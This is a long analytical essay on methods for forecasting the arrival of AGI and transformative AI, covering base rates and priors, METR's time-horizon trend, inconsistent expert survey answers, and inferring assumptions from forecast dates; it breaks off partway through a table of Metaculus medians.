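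However, a base rate is only as good a constraint on forecasts as the reference class behind it. The classes Davidson actually uses include ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop. He lists 11 examples with a median completion time of 75 years. Seventy-five years from 1956, when AI research began at Dartmouth, is 2031. Davidson doesn't treat that date as a forecast, and it would be rash to do so, because a list of completed projects leaves out those that people abandoned or are still working on. He calls all his arguments from reference classes fairly weak and thinks reasonable estimates could differ from his by a factor of three or more in either direction.

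### Starting from ignorance

A forecaster who distrusts every reference class might try to start with no opinion. The mathematician Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and at first assumed that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 was equally likely.

For AGI, each year of research can be a trial, and so far all of them have failed. If the yearly chance is *p*, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging *p* over all its possible values, with more weight on values that make the failures likely, gives the chance of success in the next year:

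∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. With 64 failed years by the end of 2020, the chance for 2021 was 1 in 66, and the chance by the end of 2036 was about 20%.

Davidson shows that the rule is a strange way to represent ignorance. Before any failures, *n* is 0, so somebody in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial. It falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials, though nothing about AI has changed.

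His remedy is to let the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, 1/*N*, where Laplace's rule has *N* = 2. With Davidson's preferred setting for how quickly failures count as evidence, the chance on the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). The chance of another failure is therefore (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*), the chance of a failure after that is (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1), and so on. When one multiplies *m* of these fractions, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). The chance of success within the next *m* trials is one minus this:

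*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

If 2026 ends without AGI, 70 years of attempts will have failed. For each choice of *N*, the table shows the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 and the date by which AGI would have had a 50% chance of arriving, as forecast in 1956.

| Chance in the first year | Even chance by, as seen from 1956 | Chance in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1957 | 12.3% |
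| 1 in 50 | 2005 | 7.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 2055 | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 2255 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2955 | 0.9% |

Davidson's central choice for the starting yearly chance of AGI is 1 in 300, and he favours the range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Seventy years of failure lower a starting chance of 1 in 300 only to 1 in 370. In this framework, a sceptic's very low forecast therefore comes mostly from assuming, before anyone had tried, that AGI would take centuries, even if the sceptic attributes it to the seventy years of failure.

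With 1 in 300, the same formula gave about 4.2% for AGI by 2036 when Davidson published in 2021. It now gives 2.6% for the same date, because the six years since then count as six more failures. During those years AI systems became able to complete software tasks that take a person a week, but the formula ignores progress that falls short of AGI. Davidson intended this. He asks what people should believe if they had been in isolation since 1956 and had heard only about the resources going into AI research and whether AGI had arrived. He expects readers to adjust the answer for everything else they know. In 2021 he thought the omission made near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. As of late 2026, it more likely makes them too low.

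A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the framework useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" and no sensible probability to assign to one. Davidson's report partly answers this objection. Forecasters can drop the trials and consider directly how much time or effort AGI will need, and the same mathematics describes that uncertainty. Davidson also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Its yearly chances started much lower but came within a factor of two of the simpler model's after a few decades. So assuming independent yearly attempts may be harmless. But forecasters still have to choose *N*, and the commenter is right that the mathematics does not supply it.

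### Counting effort instead of years

Treating each calendar year as one trial gives 1960, when the field was tiny, as much weight as 2026. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a given percentage increase in the total research effort so far, or in the computing power ("compute") used to develop the largest AI systems.

Counting compute doublings instead of years as trials can raise a forecast considerably, as an example with invented numbers shows. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 implies a 14% chance of AGI in the first fifty years. Suppose that compute doubled 30 times in those fifty years and another 30 times in the next twenty, and will double 20 times in the coming decade. If each doubling is a trial, the same 14% requires a first-trial chance of about 1 in 180. The chance for the coming decade is then 20/(180 + 60 + 20 − 1), or nearly 8%, compared with about 2.6% when each year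 is a trial. Both calculations start from the same view of how hard AGI looked at the beginning, but the second gives more weight to a decade in which compute grows quickly.

Davidson's own results show the same effect. His central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% using calendar years, 8% using research effort and 15% using compute. The two higher figures depend on forecasts of research effort or compute, which he made by projecting recent trends. The priors behind them therefore contain a trend line and are no longer statements of ignorance about AI.

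To reach a single figure of 8%, he gave each way of counting an initial weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible, then updated these weights to account for the failures so far. He says he set the initial weights by intuition. Other settings he finds plausible give figures from 1% to 18%.

### Extending the time horizon

Kokotajlo lists extrapolating a trend under the outside view, but lists extrapolating a trend and arguing that it is the right one under the inside view. Yet anyone who extrapolates a trend has chosen it over others, even if they don't argue for the choice.

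The trend that many forecasters now pick is METR's time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed as a way to express the abilities of AI systems in human terms. On 8 May 2026, METR gave a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported. Suppose that the milestone is an 80% horizon of one working month, about 167 hours. The number of doublings required is

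log₂(167 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 5.75

If the horizon doubles every seven months, this takes 40 months, until September 2029. If it doubles every four months, this takes 23 months, until April 2028. With the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November, the date would be January 2028.

The choice of doubling time depends mainly on which part of the record a forecaster trusts. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days over the whole period, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The long record has more data, but companies have changed how they build AI systems, so the early years may be a poor guide. The recent record avoids that problem but covers fewer models and may reflect a temporary burst of progress.

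The calculation assumes that the pace stays constant. METR found that steady doubling fits the data for models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, though no fit to past data can rule out a later one. Lifland and colleagues expect the pace to increase, because AI is speeding up AI research. To predict whether the pace will change, a forecaster needs a belief about what drives the trend.

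Most forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's April survey did not extend the trend line. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and even at the slower historical pace of seven months per doubling, it would reach eight hours by September 2027. The median superforecaster expected that in 2028 and the median expert in 2030. If the experts meant the middle of 2030, their date implies a doubling time of about 21 months, three times as long. They may have been too cautious, since Mythos achieved almost half of the necessary doublings before the survey closed.

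### What the horizon measures

A forecaster who extends METR's time horizon trend also relies on METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that an expert estimated the human time for 29% of METR's 228 tasks because METR had no valid measurements for them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's hardest tasks went to its strongest human testers, a possible bias that the check leaves out.

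Another assumption is that each doubling of the horizon is a similar step. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. So a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. They don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, and difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that flat stretch. But the curve could be flat or steep again for tasks longer than those METR has. With its tasks as of May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and a working month is ten times that. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way temperature does, so a steady slope on a chart need not mean steady progress in capability.

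The choice of tasks is a bigger concern. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score most of them. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours, not someone who knows the project. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all kinds of paid work. Averages also hide differences between tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so someone whose job consists of the tasks it always failed would get no help from it.

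Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. He estimates that an extrapolation of METR's trend gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon at Google (about 9 minutes). Starting from 12 minutes, it takes 9.7 doublings to reach a working month. The date becomes late 2029 if each doubling takes four months, and spring 2032 if each takes seven. Naam thinks even these rates would be too fast, because the horizon for OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October.

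His comparison has weaknesses. The 26.7 hours was converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than measured by METR. Critics also suggested that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies, and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth of the short tasks were impossible, no system could reach an 80% success rate on them, however capable it was. The true gap may therefore be much smaller than 133. There is probably still a gap, since the best models also failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee when Hong tested them on real work.

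Finally, the target length has to correspond to the milestone. One argument for a working month is that managers seldom assign longer work without checking on it. But a system with an 80% horizon of a month would still fail a fifth of month-long tasks, and nobody has shown that it could replace an AI researcher, let alone a whole workforce. Using a working year instead adds 3.6 doublings. If the missing abilities are things like earning a client's trust, even the longest tasks on this scale may not be enough.

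### The assumptions that do most of the work

The table starts from the April 2028 date, which assumes a four-month doubling time and a target of one working month, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Doubling time is 10% longer | 2 months later |
| Human task times are wrong by a factor of 2.3 | 5 months earlier or later |
| Target is a working year | 14 months later |
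| Doubling time is seven months | 17 months later |
| Starting point is 12 minutes in September 2026 | 20 months later |

Errors in measuring how long people take to do the tasks, which critics of METR's chart often discuss, affect the forecast date much less than the choice of tasks, target and period. Together, a 12-minute starting point, a target of one working year and a seven-month doubling time move the date to the middle of 2034.

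Some assumptions in Davidson's framework have only a modest effect on its forecasts. Giving past failures to build AGI twice as much weight lowers next year's chance only from 1 in 370 to 1 in 440. Starting the count in 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, raises the ten-year chance from 2.6% to 3.0%. The assumed chance of AGI in the first year of the count has a larger effect. Davidson thinks one could just about defend values from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50, which give ten-year chances from 0.3% to 7.8%. Reference classes are supposed to narrow this range, but they can do so only after someone has decided which past technologies AGI resembles.

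These large assumptions are all judgements about what AI resembles, how hard it is to build, and what a system must be able to do to count as transformative. The professor makes the same judgements when she says that one obstacle remains. A base rate or a trend line can make them easier to see and dispute if the forecaster reports the reference class, the first-year chance or the target length along with the date.

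## What inconsistent survey answers reveal

Forecasts seldom come with a reference class, a first-year chance or a target length, and researchers answering a survey typically give only a number. But some surveys contain pairs of questions whose answers should agree, and we can learn something about the reasoning behind the numbers by checking whether they do.

### The coherence test

Suppose a survey asks the professor by what year transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving. Her hazard rates give 2035. If the survey asks for the chance of arrival by the end of 2035, the same rates give about 50%. Both questions are about the same point on a curve, so anyone who answers them from a single model will give matching answers. If the professor answers 2035 to the first question and 25% to the second, no single curve fits both answers.

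Logic also limits the answers to less similar questions. If event A cannot happen without event B, then A can never be the more likely of the two to have happened by a given date. Writing *F*(*t*) for the chance that an event has happened by date *t*,

*F*ᴀ(*t*) ≤ *F*ʙ(*t*) for every *t*.

This is true whatever the right model of AI is, so an analyst can apply the test without knowing that model.

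The professor's two answers may conflict because she understood the questions differently, made an assumption in only one answer, or never had a settled view. Matching answers don't prove that someone has a theory of AI, because a student who has memorised "50% by 2035" from the professor will also give matching answers.

### Tasks and occupations

In October 2023, AI Impacts emailed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. The low response rate may make the sample unrepresentative of the field, but it doesn't invalidate comparisons between wordings, because AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents so that the survey could include more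 questions.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a newer survey, from 2024. The 2023 survey is more useful for testing coherence because it is larger and because Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) reanalysed its raw answers.

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns tasks, and another 774 answered the one about full automation of labour (FAOL), which concerns occupations. The combined forecasts reached a 50% probability in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL.

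Grace and colleagues call this gap surprising. Occupations consist of tasks, and FAOL requires only that the machines *could* be built, so the inequality above means FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Yet the gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Different people answered the two questions, but random groups of this size should have much the same opinions on average. At least some respondents would therefore have given a different date if asked the other question, though the gap doesn't show that any particular person holds contradictory views.

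Respondents may have made different assumptions for the two questions. Only the HLMI question told them to assume that science continues without major disruption, so their FAOL dates might reflect a fear of war or collapse. In Adamczewski's recalculation, HLMI has a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL only a 20% chance by 2051. If disruption alone explained the difference, respondents would on average have to give it at least a 60% chance by 2051, since a 40% chance of no disruption times a 50% chance of HLMI is 20%. That seems much too pessimistic for most of them.

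Grace and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have thought of manual work only when the question was about occupations, or may have given dates for the adoption of AI despite being told to consider only feasibility. Another part of the survey offers little support for the first suggestion. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77.

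Naming that occupation may explain part of the gap. Labour is fully automatable only when the last occupation can be automated, so someone who has just thought of a very hard occupation will give a late date. HLMI also depends on the last task, but the HLMI respondents did not have to name one. If they pictured typical tasks instead, their 2047 forecast depends on an unstated assumption that the hardest tasks will become automatable soon after the ordinary ones.

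### Asking for years or for probabilities

People can disagree about what "task" and "occupation" mean, but the survey also varied how it asked about the same milestone, HLMI. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Judging by the fitted curves, the first half thought HLMI had an even chance of arriving within 17 years, and the second half within 34.

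The raw answers show the same effect. The table gives the median answers from Adamczewski's reanalysis.

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 years | 30% |
| FAOL | 70 years | 2% |

If the wording made no difference, the HLMI respondents in the right-hand column should have said about 50%. Changing both the wording and the milestone has an even larger effect, although HLMI and FAOL may be the same event. The typical respondent asked for a year gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 20 years, while the typical respondent asked for a probability gave FAOL a 2% chance over the same period.

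The question format affects answers even for a milestone as concrete as automating retail sales. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. Among those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, only about 15% gave a year later than 2043.

Both question formats can bias the answers. A person who must say when the chance will reach 90% may assume that it will reach 90% someday. A sceptic can reject that assumption only by writing an enormous number, and a few evidently did, since the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. A person who must give the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years can enter 5% three times, but may also take those periods as a hint about which timescales are reasonable. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate, and they give both equal weight.

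### What the averaging adds

The well-known date of 2047 combines forecasts from two groups, one whose answers gave 2040 and another whose answers gave 2057. Grace and colleagues calculated it by fitting a gamma curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. Both steps add assumptions that no respondent made.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so in general it cannot match all three of a person's answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski judges that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. When he replaced them with flexible curves that match all three answers exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed. The gamma curve is therefore a problem mainly for readers who want to know a particular respondent's views.

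The rule for combining the curves matters much more. Grace and colleagues took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Suppose two experts are certain FAOL will come by 2060 and a third is certain it won't come before 2800. Between those dates the mean probability is 67%, so it doesn't reach 80% until at least 2800. The median probability is 100% from 2060 onwards. Adamczewski found this kind of split among the actual respondents, with one large cluster giving FAOL probabilities near zero for 2080 and 2100 and another giving probabilities near one.

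He prefers the median, and also pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, because he regards them as two wordings of one question. His calculations give these dates:

| Answers used | Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both | Flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

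His code gives 2110 for the FAOL median, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The same survey can thus support a headline of 2047, 2073 or 2110. He prefers to report no median and to say instead that experts think full automation unlikely (20%) by 2048 and likely (80%) by 2103.

Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and chose it partly for convenience, since it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years. Another option is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more influence to extreme views. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 3.2%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. Adamczewski couldn't apply this rule directly because many respondents gave probabilities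 of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer overrides all the rest. He could apply it after capping the extreme answers, and found that treating everything below 10% as 10% and everything above 90% as 90% gives roughly the same result as the ordinary mean. Anyone who quotes 2047 has in effect accepted that very confident researchers deserve little extra influence. This may be right, but the survey did not ask respondents about it.

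People who cite the survey also choose which of its headline dates to report. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### Percentages, odds and vote shares

Answers to the timeline questions differed twofold between formats, but the difference can be much larger for very small probabilities. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median estimate was 5% when they answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given the odds of events such as being struck by lightning as examples.

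No set of assumptions about the world makes both numbers reasonable. But the second group had both a different format and a list of rare events for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. One of the institute's researchers has also argued that the result reflects a special difficulty in measuring low probabilities and is weak evidence about surveys in general. That is fair for timelines, because someone choosing between 30% and 50% can't be wrong by as large a factor, and AI researchers have presumably thought about AI more than most people have thought about extinction.

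The researchers in the 2023 survey were steadier. AI Impacts asked them in three ways for the percentage chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. The median was 5% for future AI advances causing it, 5% for AI advances causing it within the next hundred years, and 10% for it happening because humans cannot control advanced AI. These answers are within a factor of two of each other, but they are still inconsistent, because a catastrophe caused by uncontrollable AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI and cannot be more likely than the whole category. Mentioning loss of control may have reminded people of a danger they had overlooked in the broader question.

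The institute gave its expert panel, LEAP, descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. The original version of *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* misinterpreted the answers as probabilities, stating that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of rapid progress. In November 2025, critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, including the writer titotal, objected that a share of votes is not a probability.

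One panellist might be sure that opinion in 2030 will be divided, with 23% of the panel choosing "rapid". Another might think there is a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Both expect an average share of 23%. But the first gives "rapid" no chance of winning the vote, because the winner among three options needs at least a third. The second gives it a 23% chance of winning, and might have entered 0% as the single most likely share. A reader who sees only the answers cannot tell these beliefs apart.

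The institute changed the report and the announcement, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. One of the report's authors defended the question itself, because a future vote makes it possible to score the answers and reward accurate forecasters. The same author said some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. One critic thought it described something close to artificial general intelligence, since it included AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. If panellists disagreed that much, two of them could have predicted the same votes while expecting very different things from AI.

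### Several models or none

The mismatches may mean that people have more than one working model, and that a question's wording determines which one they use. "Every task" may make a researcher think of benchmarks, which AI systems have been passing quickly, while "every occupation" may bring to mind a particular surgeon or colleague and everything that person does in a week. Each picture leads to a date, and the researcher has never had a reason to compare the two.

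The other reading is that most respondents had no date in mind until they saw the question, and made one up from whatever the wording suggested. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls the 2023 survey "full of contradictions" and suspects that respondents put little thought into many of their answers. When Grace and colleagues asked in the same survey how much slower AI progress would have been with half as much funding, computing power or other inputs, they received many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and they suspect that some people misunderstood the question.

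Both readings predict a steady gap between HLMI and FAOL, so its persistence across 2016, 2022 and 2023 does little to distinguish them. Answers guessed on the spot could still produce one, because the same wording would tend to suggest the same things to people each time.

Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differ depending on whether respondents are asked for years or probabilities. This difference is more informative than the one between tasks and occupations, which a researcher might well model separately. It is hard to see why anyone would use a different model of HLMI just because the answer had to be a percentage instead of a year, so the difference suggests that many respondents settled on an exact number only when they had to write it down.

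Respondents still based their answers on something. The median estimate of the chance within 20 years was 50% for automating retail sales and 2% for automating all occupations. The first number has to be at least as high as the second, because retail sales is one of those occupations, but the size of the difference suggests that people had some idea of which jobs are hard for machines. Most plausibly, many respondents have beliefs about AI that rule out some dates but leave a wide range open, and the wording of the question affects where in that range they answer. A belief that HLMI is probably decades away is compatible with both 17 years and 34. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than say that experts disagree, since the wide spread of answers comes partly from the wording.

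The two readings have different consequences for Epstein's claim that anyone who ventures a projection is running a model. If people have several working models, the claim holds, but a forecaster's stated timeline reflects whichever model the question brought to mind. An analyst who wants to know the forecaster's assumptions has to find out which model that was, and the forecaster has to decide which one she trusts. If people construct their answers on the spot, many of them were not running any pre-existing model of AI, and Epstein's claim is true of them only if a few seconds of improvisation count as a model.

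The weaker claim, that a reasonable forecast needs supporting assumptions, holds on both readings. A median of 17 years is sensible only if something about the evidence favours it over 34, whether or not the respondent knows what. But the claim covers only forecasts that respond to evidence, and whether a question asks for a year or a percentage is not evidence about AI. To the extent that the format determined the number, the respondent, like the man who drew a year from a hat, was not responding to evidence.

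Asking the same person both questions would be a better way to tell the readings apart. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2022 survey report, matched the answers of 49 people who had taken part in two surveys three years apart, but in that time someone with a stable model could have changed her date because of the news. It would be cleaner to ask each person both versions a few minutes apart and then point out any mismatch. Someone with a working model should be able to explain which answer is wrong and why, whereas someone who had improvised both would probably choose something in between.

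## Inferring assumptions from dates, revisions and investments

Most people who want to know the assumptions behind a published forecast can't ask the forecaster follow-up questions. They can still infer a good deal from the dates given, how the forecaster has revised them, and where investors put their money.

### From three dates to hazard rates

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 15 and 90% within 50, without any reasons. These answers fix her average hazard rate between any two of the dates. If *S*(*a*) is the chance that the milestone has *not* arrived by year *a*, the average yearly hazard between years *a* and *b* is

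*h* = 1 − (*S*(*b*) ÷ *S*(*a*))^(1/(*b* − *a*))

Between years 5 and 15, the chance that transformative AI has not arrived falls from 90% to 50%, so *h* is 1 − (0.5 ÷ 0.9)^(1/10), or about 5.7%.

| Period | Chance of no arrival, start to end | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| Years 0–5 | 100% to 90% | 2.1% |
| Years 5–15 | 90% to 50% | 5.7% |
| Years 15–50 | 50% to 10% | 4.5% |
| Constant rate implied by the median | 100% to 50% over 15 years | 4.5% |

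(With continuous compounding, which some analysts prefer, the 5.7% becomes 5.9% and the 4.5% becomes 4.6%.)

A constant 4.5% chance of arrival each year would reproduce her 15-year and 50-year answers almost exactly, but it would give a 21% chance within five years, whereas she said 10%. She therefore expects something to change between years 5 and 15, and one can ask her what. Perhaps she thinks that researchers still lack an important idea, that companies must first build more power stations, or that AI will by then be speeding up AI research. Or she may reply that she had never noticed the difference, which would suggest that she chose the three dates separately.

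A rising hazard rate is more informative than a falling one. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to AGI being easy, with a steady 10% chance of arriving each year, and hard, with a steady 1% chance. Her hazard rate starts at 5.5%. After fifteen years without AGI, she would think it is probably hard, and her rate for the next year would be only 2.7%, although she never expected progress to slow down. The fall from 5.7% to 4.5% in the table may reflect only the same kind of uncertainty. But no mixture of steady rates can produce a rise, so the increase after year 5 must come from an expected change in the world.

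Rounding makes such calculations less reliable. If the forecaster's true 10% point is three years away and she rounded it to five, the rates before and after that point are 3.5% and 4.8%, which leaves a much smaller increase to explain.

The method also works on crowd forecasts. A 2026 copy of Metaculus's question on the first general AI system gives a lower quartile of March 2028, a median of November 2030 and an upper quartile of October 2036. These dates imply a hazard rate of about 14% a year between the lower quartile and the median, and 11% between the median and the upper quartile. Combining the forecasts of people who disagree can produce this decline, so it doesn't show that any of them expects a slowdown. The crowd as a whole doesn't seem to expect a particular obstacle to be overcome after 2028, since that would make the rate rise.

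### Always twenty years away

People have joked for decades that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this idea on a database of predictions going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single date, using the midpoint for a range and the median expert's answer for a survey. He made no adjustment for predictions about superintelligence or about AI slightly below human level. Of the 95 dates, 34 fell between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

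One popular explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important but far enough away that nobody will check the prediction during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

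If a forecaster said "twenty years" in 1990 and again in 2010, the simplest model that fits is a constant hazard rate of 3.4% a year, which always puts the median twenty years ahead. This view is coherent but odd for AI, because it implies that two decades of research brought the goal no closer and that two decades of failure taught her nothing about its difficulty. She may instead have believed in 1990 that a definite amount of work remained, then found by 2010 that researchers had done it and discovered that an equal amount was left. This can happen once to a reasonable forecaster, but if it keeps happening, she should add a margin to her estimates.

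The database can't show how many people reasoned in either way, because most of its entries come from different people. A cluster at twenty years could arise even if no individual predicted the same number of years twice. For example, someone who thinks AI is two centuries off has little reason to publish a date, so published dates probably lean towards the near future in every decade. Nearly two-thirds of the predictions also fell outside the 16–25 year window.

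The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala's paper, that experts and non-experts make similar predictions, is based on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports that the column Armstrong and Sotala read as "expert" actually recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, for example, a causal model. As a result, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

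Armstrong then re-sorted an edited version of the data by profession. The share of predictions falling 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% among people working specifically on AGI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. He called the data "incredibly sparse", but such a large difference suggests that the habit of predicting AI in about twenty years is found mainly among people who have built a career around AGI. Optimism may have drawn them to the subject, so the figures don't show that they chose a convenient date.

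### Which revisions a forecaster can expect

A coherent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. If she expected next year's evidence to raise her probability on average, she would already have a reason to raise it. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith warns that this rule doesn't prevent her from predicting the *direction* of her next revision.

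A forecaster can be nearly sure of revising a forecast downwards and still be coherent. Suppose an engineer gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, based on a constant 7.4% chance each year from 2027 if it hasn't already arrived. He thinks there is a 93% chance that it won't arrive in 2027, in which case his forecast for 2035 will fall to 46%. If it does arrive that year, his forecast will rise to 100%. His forecasts are coherent because these two possible revised forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average to his current 50%.

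Carlsmith points out that, by the same rule, a forecaster should never think there is more than a one in *x* chance that her probability will grow *x*-fold. Suppose she is at 10% and thinks there is a 30% chance that she will be at 50% in a few years. Those cases alone contribute 15 percentage points to the average of her future probabilities, so her current probability should be at least 15%.

Carlsmith used similar arithmetic to find a mistake of his own. In 2021 he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then at 65%. Dividing the first number by the second gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems exist. When he imagined facing them, he expected to be far more frightened than an 8% chance would suggest, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. He thinks his "gut" had never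 taken in his stated beliefs about AI progress, and that many people make the same mistake when they become alarmed at each new model despite having predicted it.

The same division works for timelines. If a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by 2035 and transformative AI a 30% chance by the same date, and thinks transformative AI requires AGI, then she implicitly gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 if AGI does. Her forecasts therefore imply an estimate of the lag between capability and effects, even if she has never thought about it.

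### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the averaging rule into a test that doesn't require knowing what evidence a person saw. They measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as π(1 − π), where π is the person's probability, so uncertainty is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in π. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

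Their example is someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the chance of two heads. She starts at 25%, where her uncertainty is ¼ × ¾ = 3/16, and she will end up certain. If the first toss is heads, she moves to 50% and then to either 100% or 0%, so her movement is (¼)² + (½)² = 5/16. If it is tails, she drops to 0% and her movement is (¼)² = 1/16. The two outcomes are equally likely, so her average movement is 3/16, the same as her initial uncertainty.

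The proof takes one line of algebra. If π changes to π′, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′)

Since π′ equals π on average, the right-hand side averages to zero. The result holds whatever the evidence is and however often it arrives.

A person who keeps changing her mind without becoming more certain is probably overreacting to news or forgetting what she knew before. Augenblick and Rabin looked for this pattern in more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their predictions moved 20% more than they should have, and those who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. If an analyst knows that a forecaster revises too much, he can infer that she gives the latest evidence more weight than her earlier views justify.

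### The Metaculus median

Few timeline forecasts have moved as much as the Metaculus estimate for the first general AI system. The median was fifty years away in 2020, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an overview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. By the end of October 2022 it had fallen to 2040, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a forum post on a forecasting tournament. The median then fell further, rose by two years, and fell again.

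| Date of forecast | Median | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | 50 |
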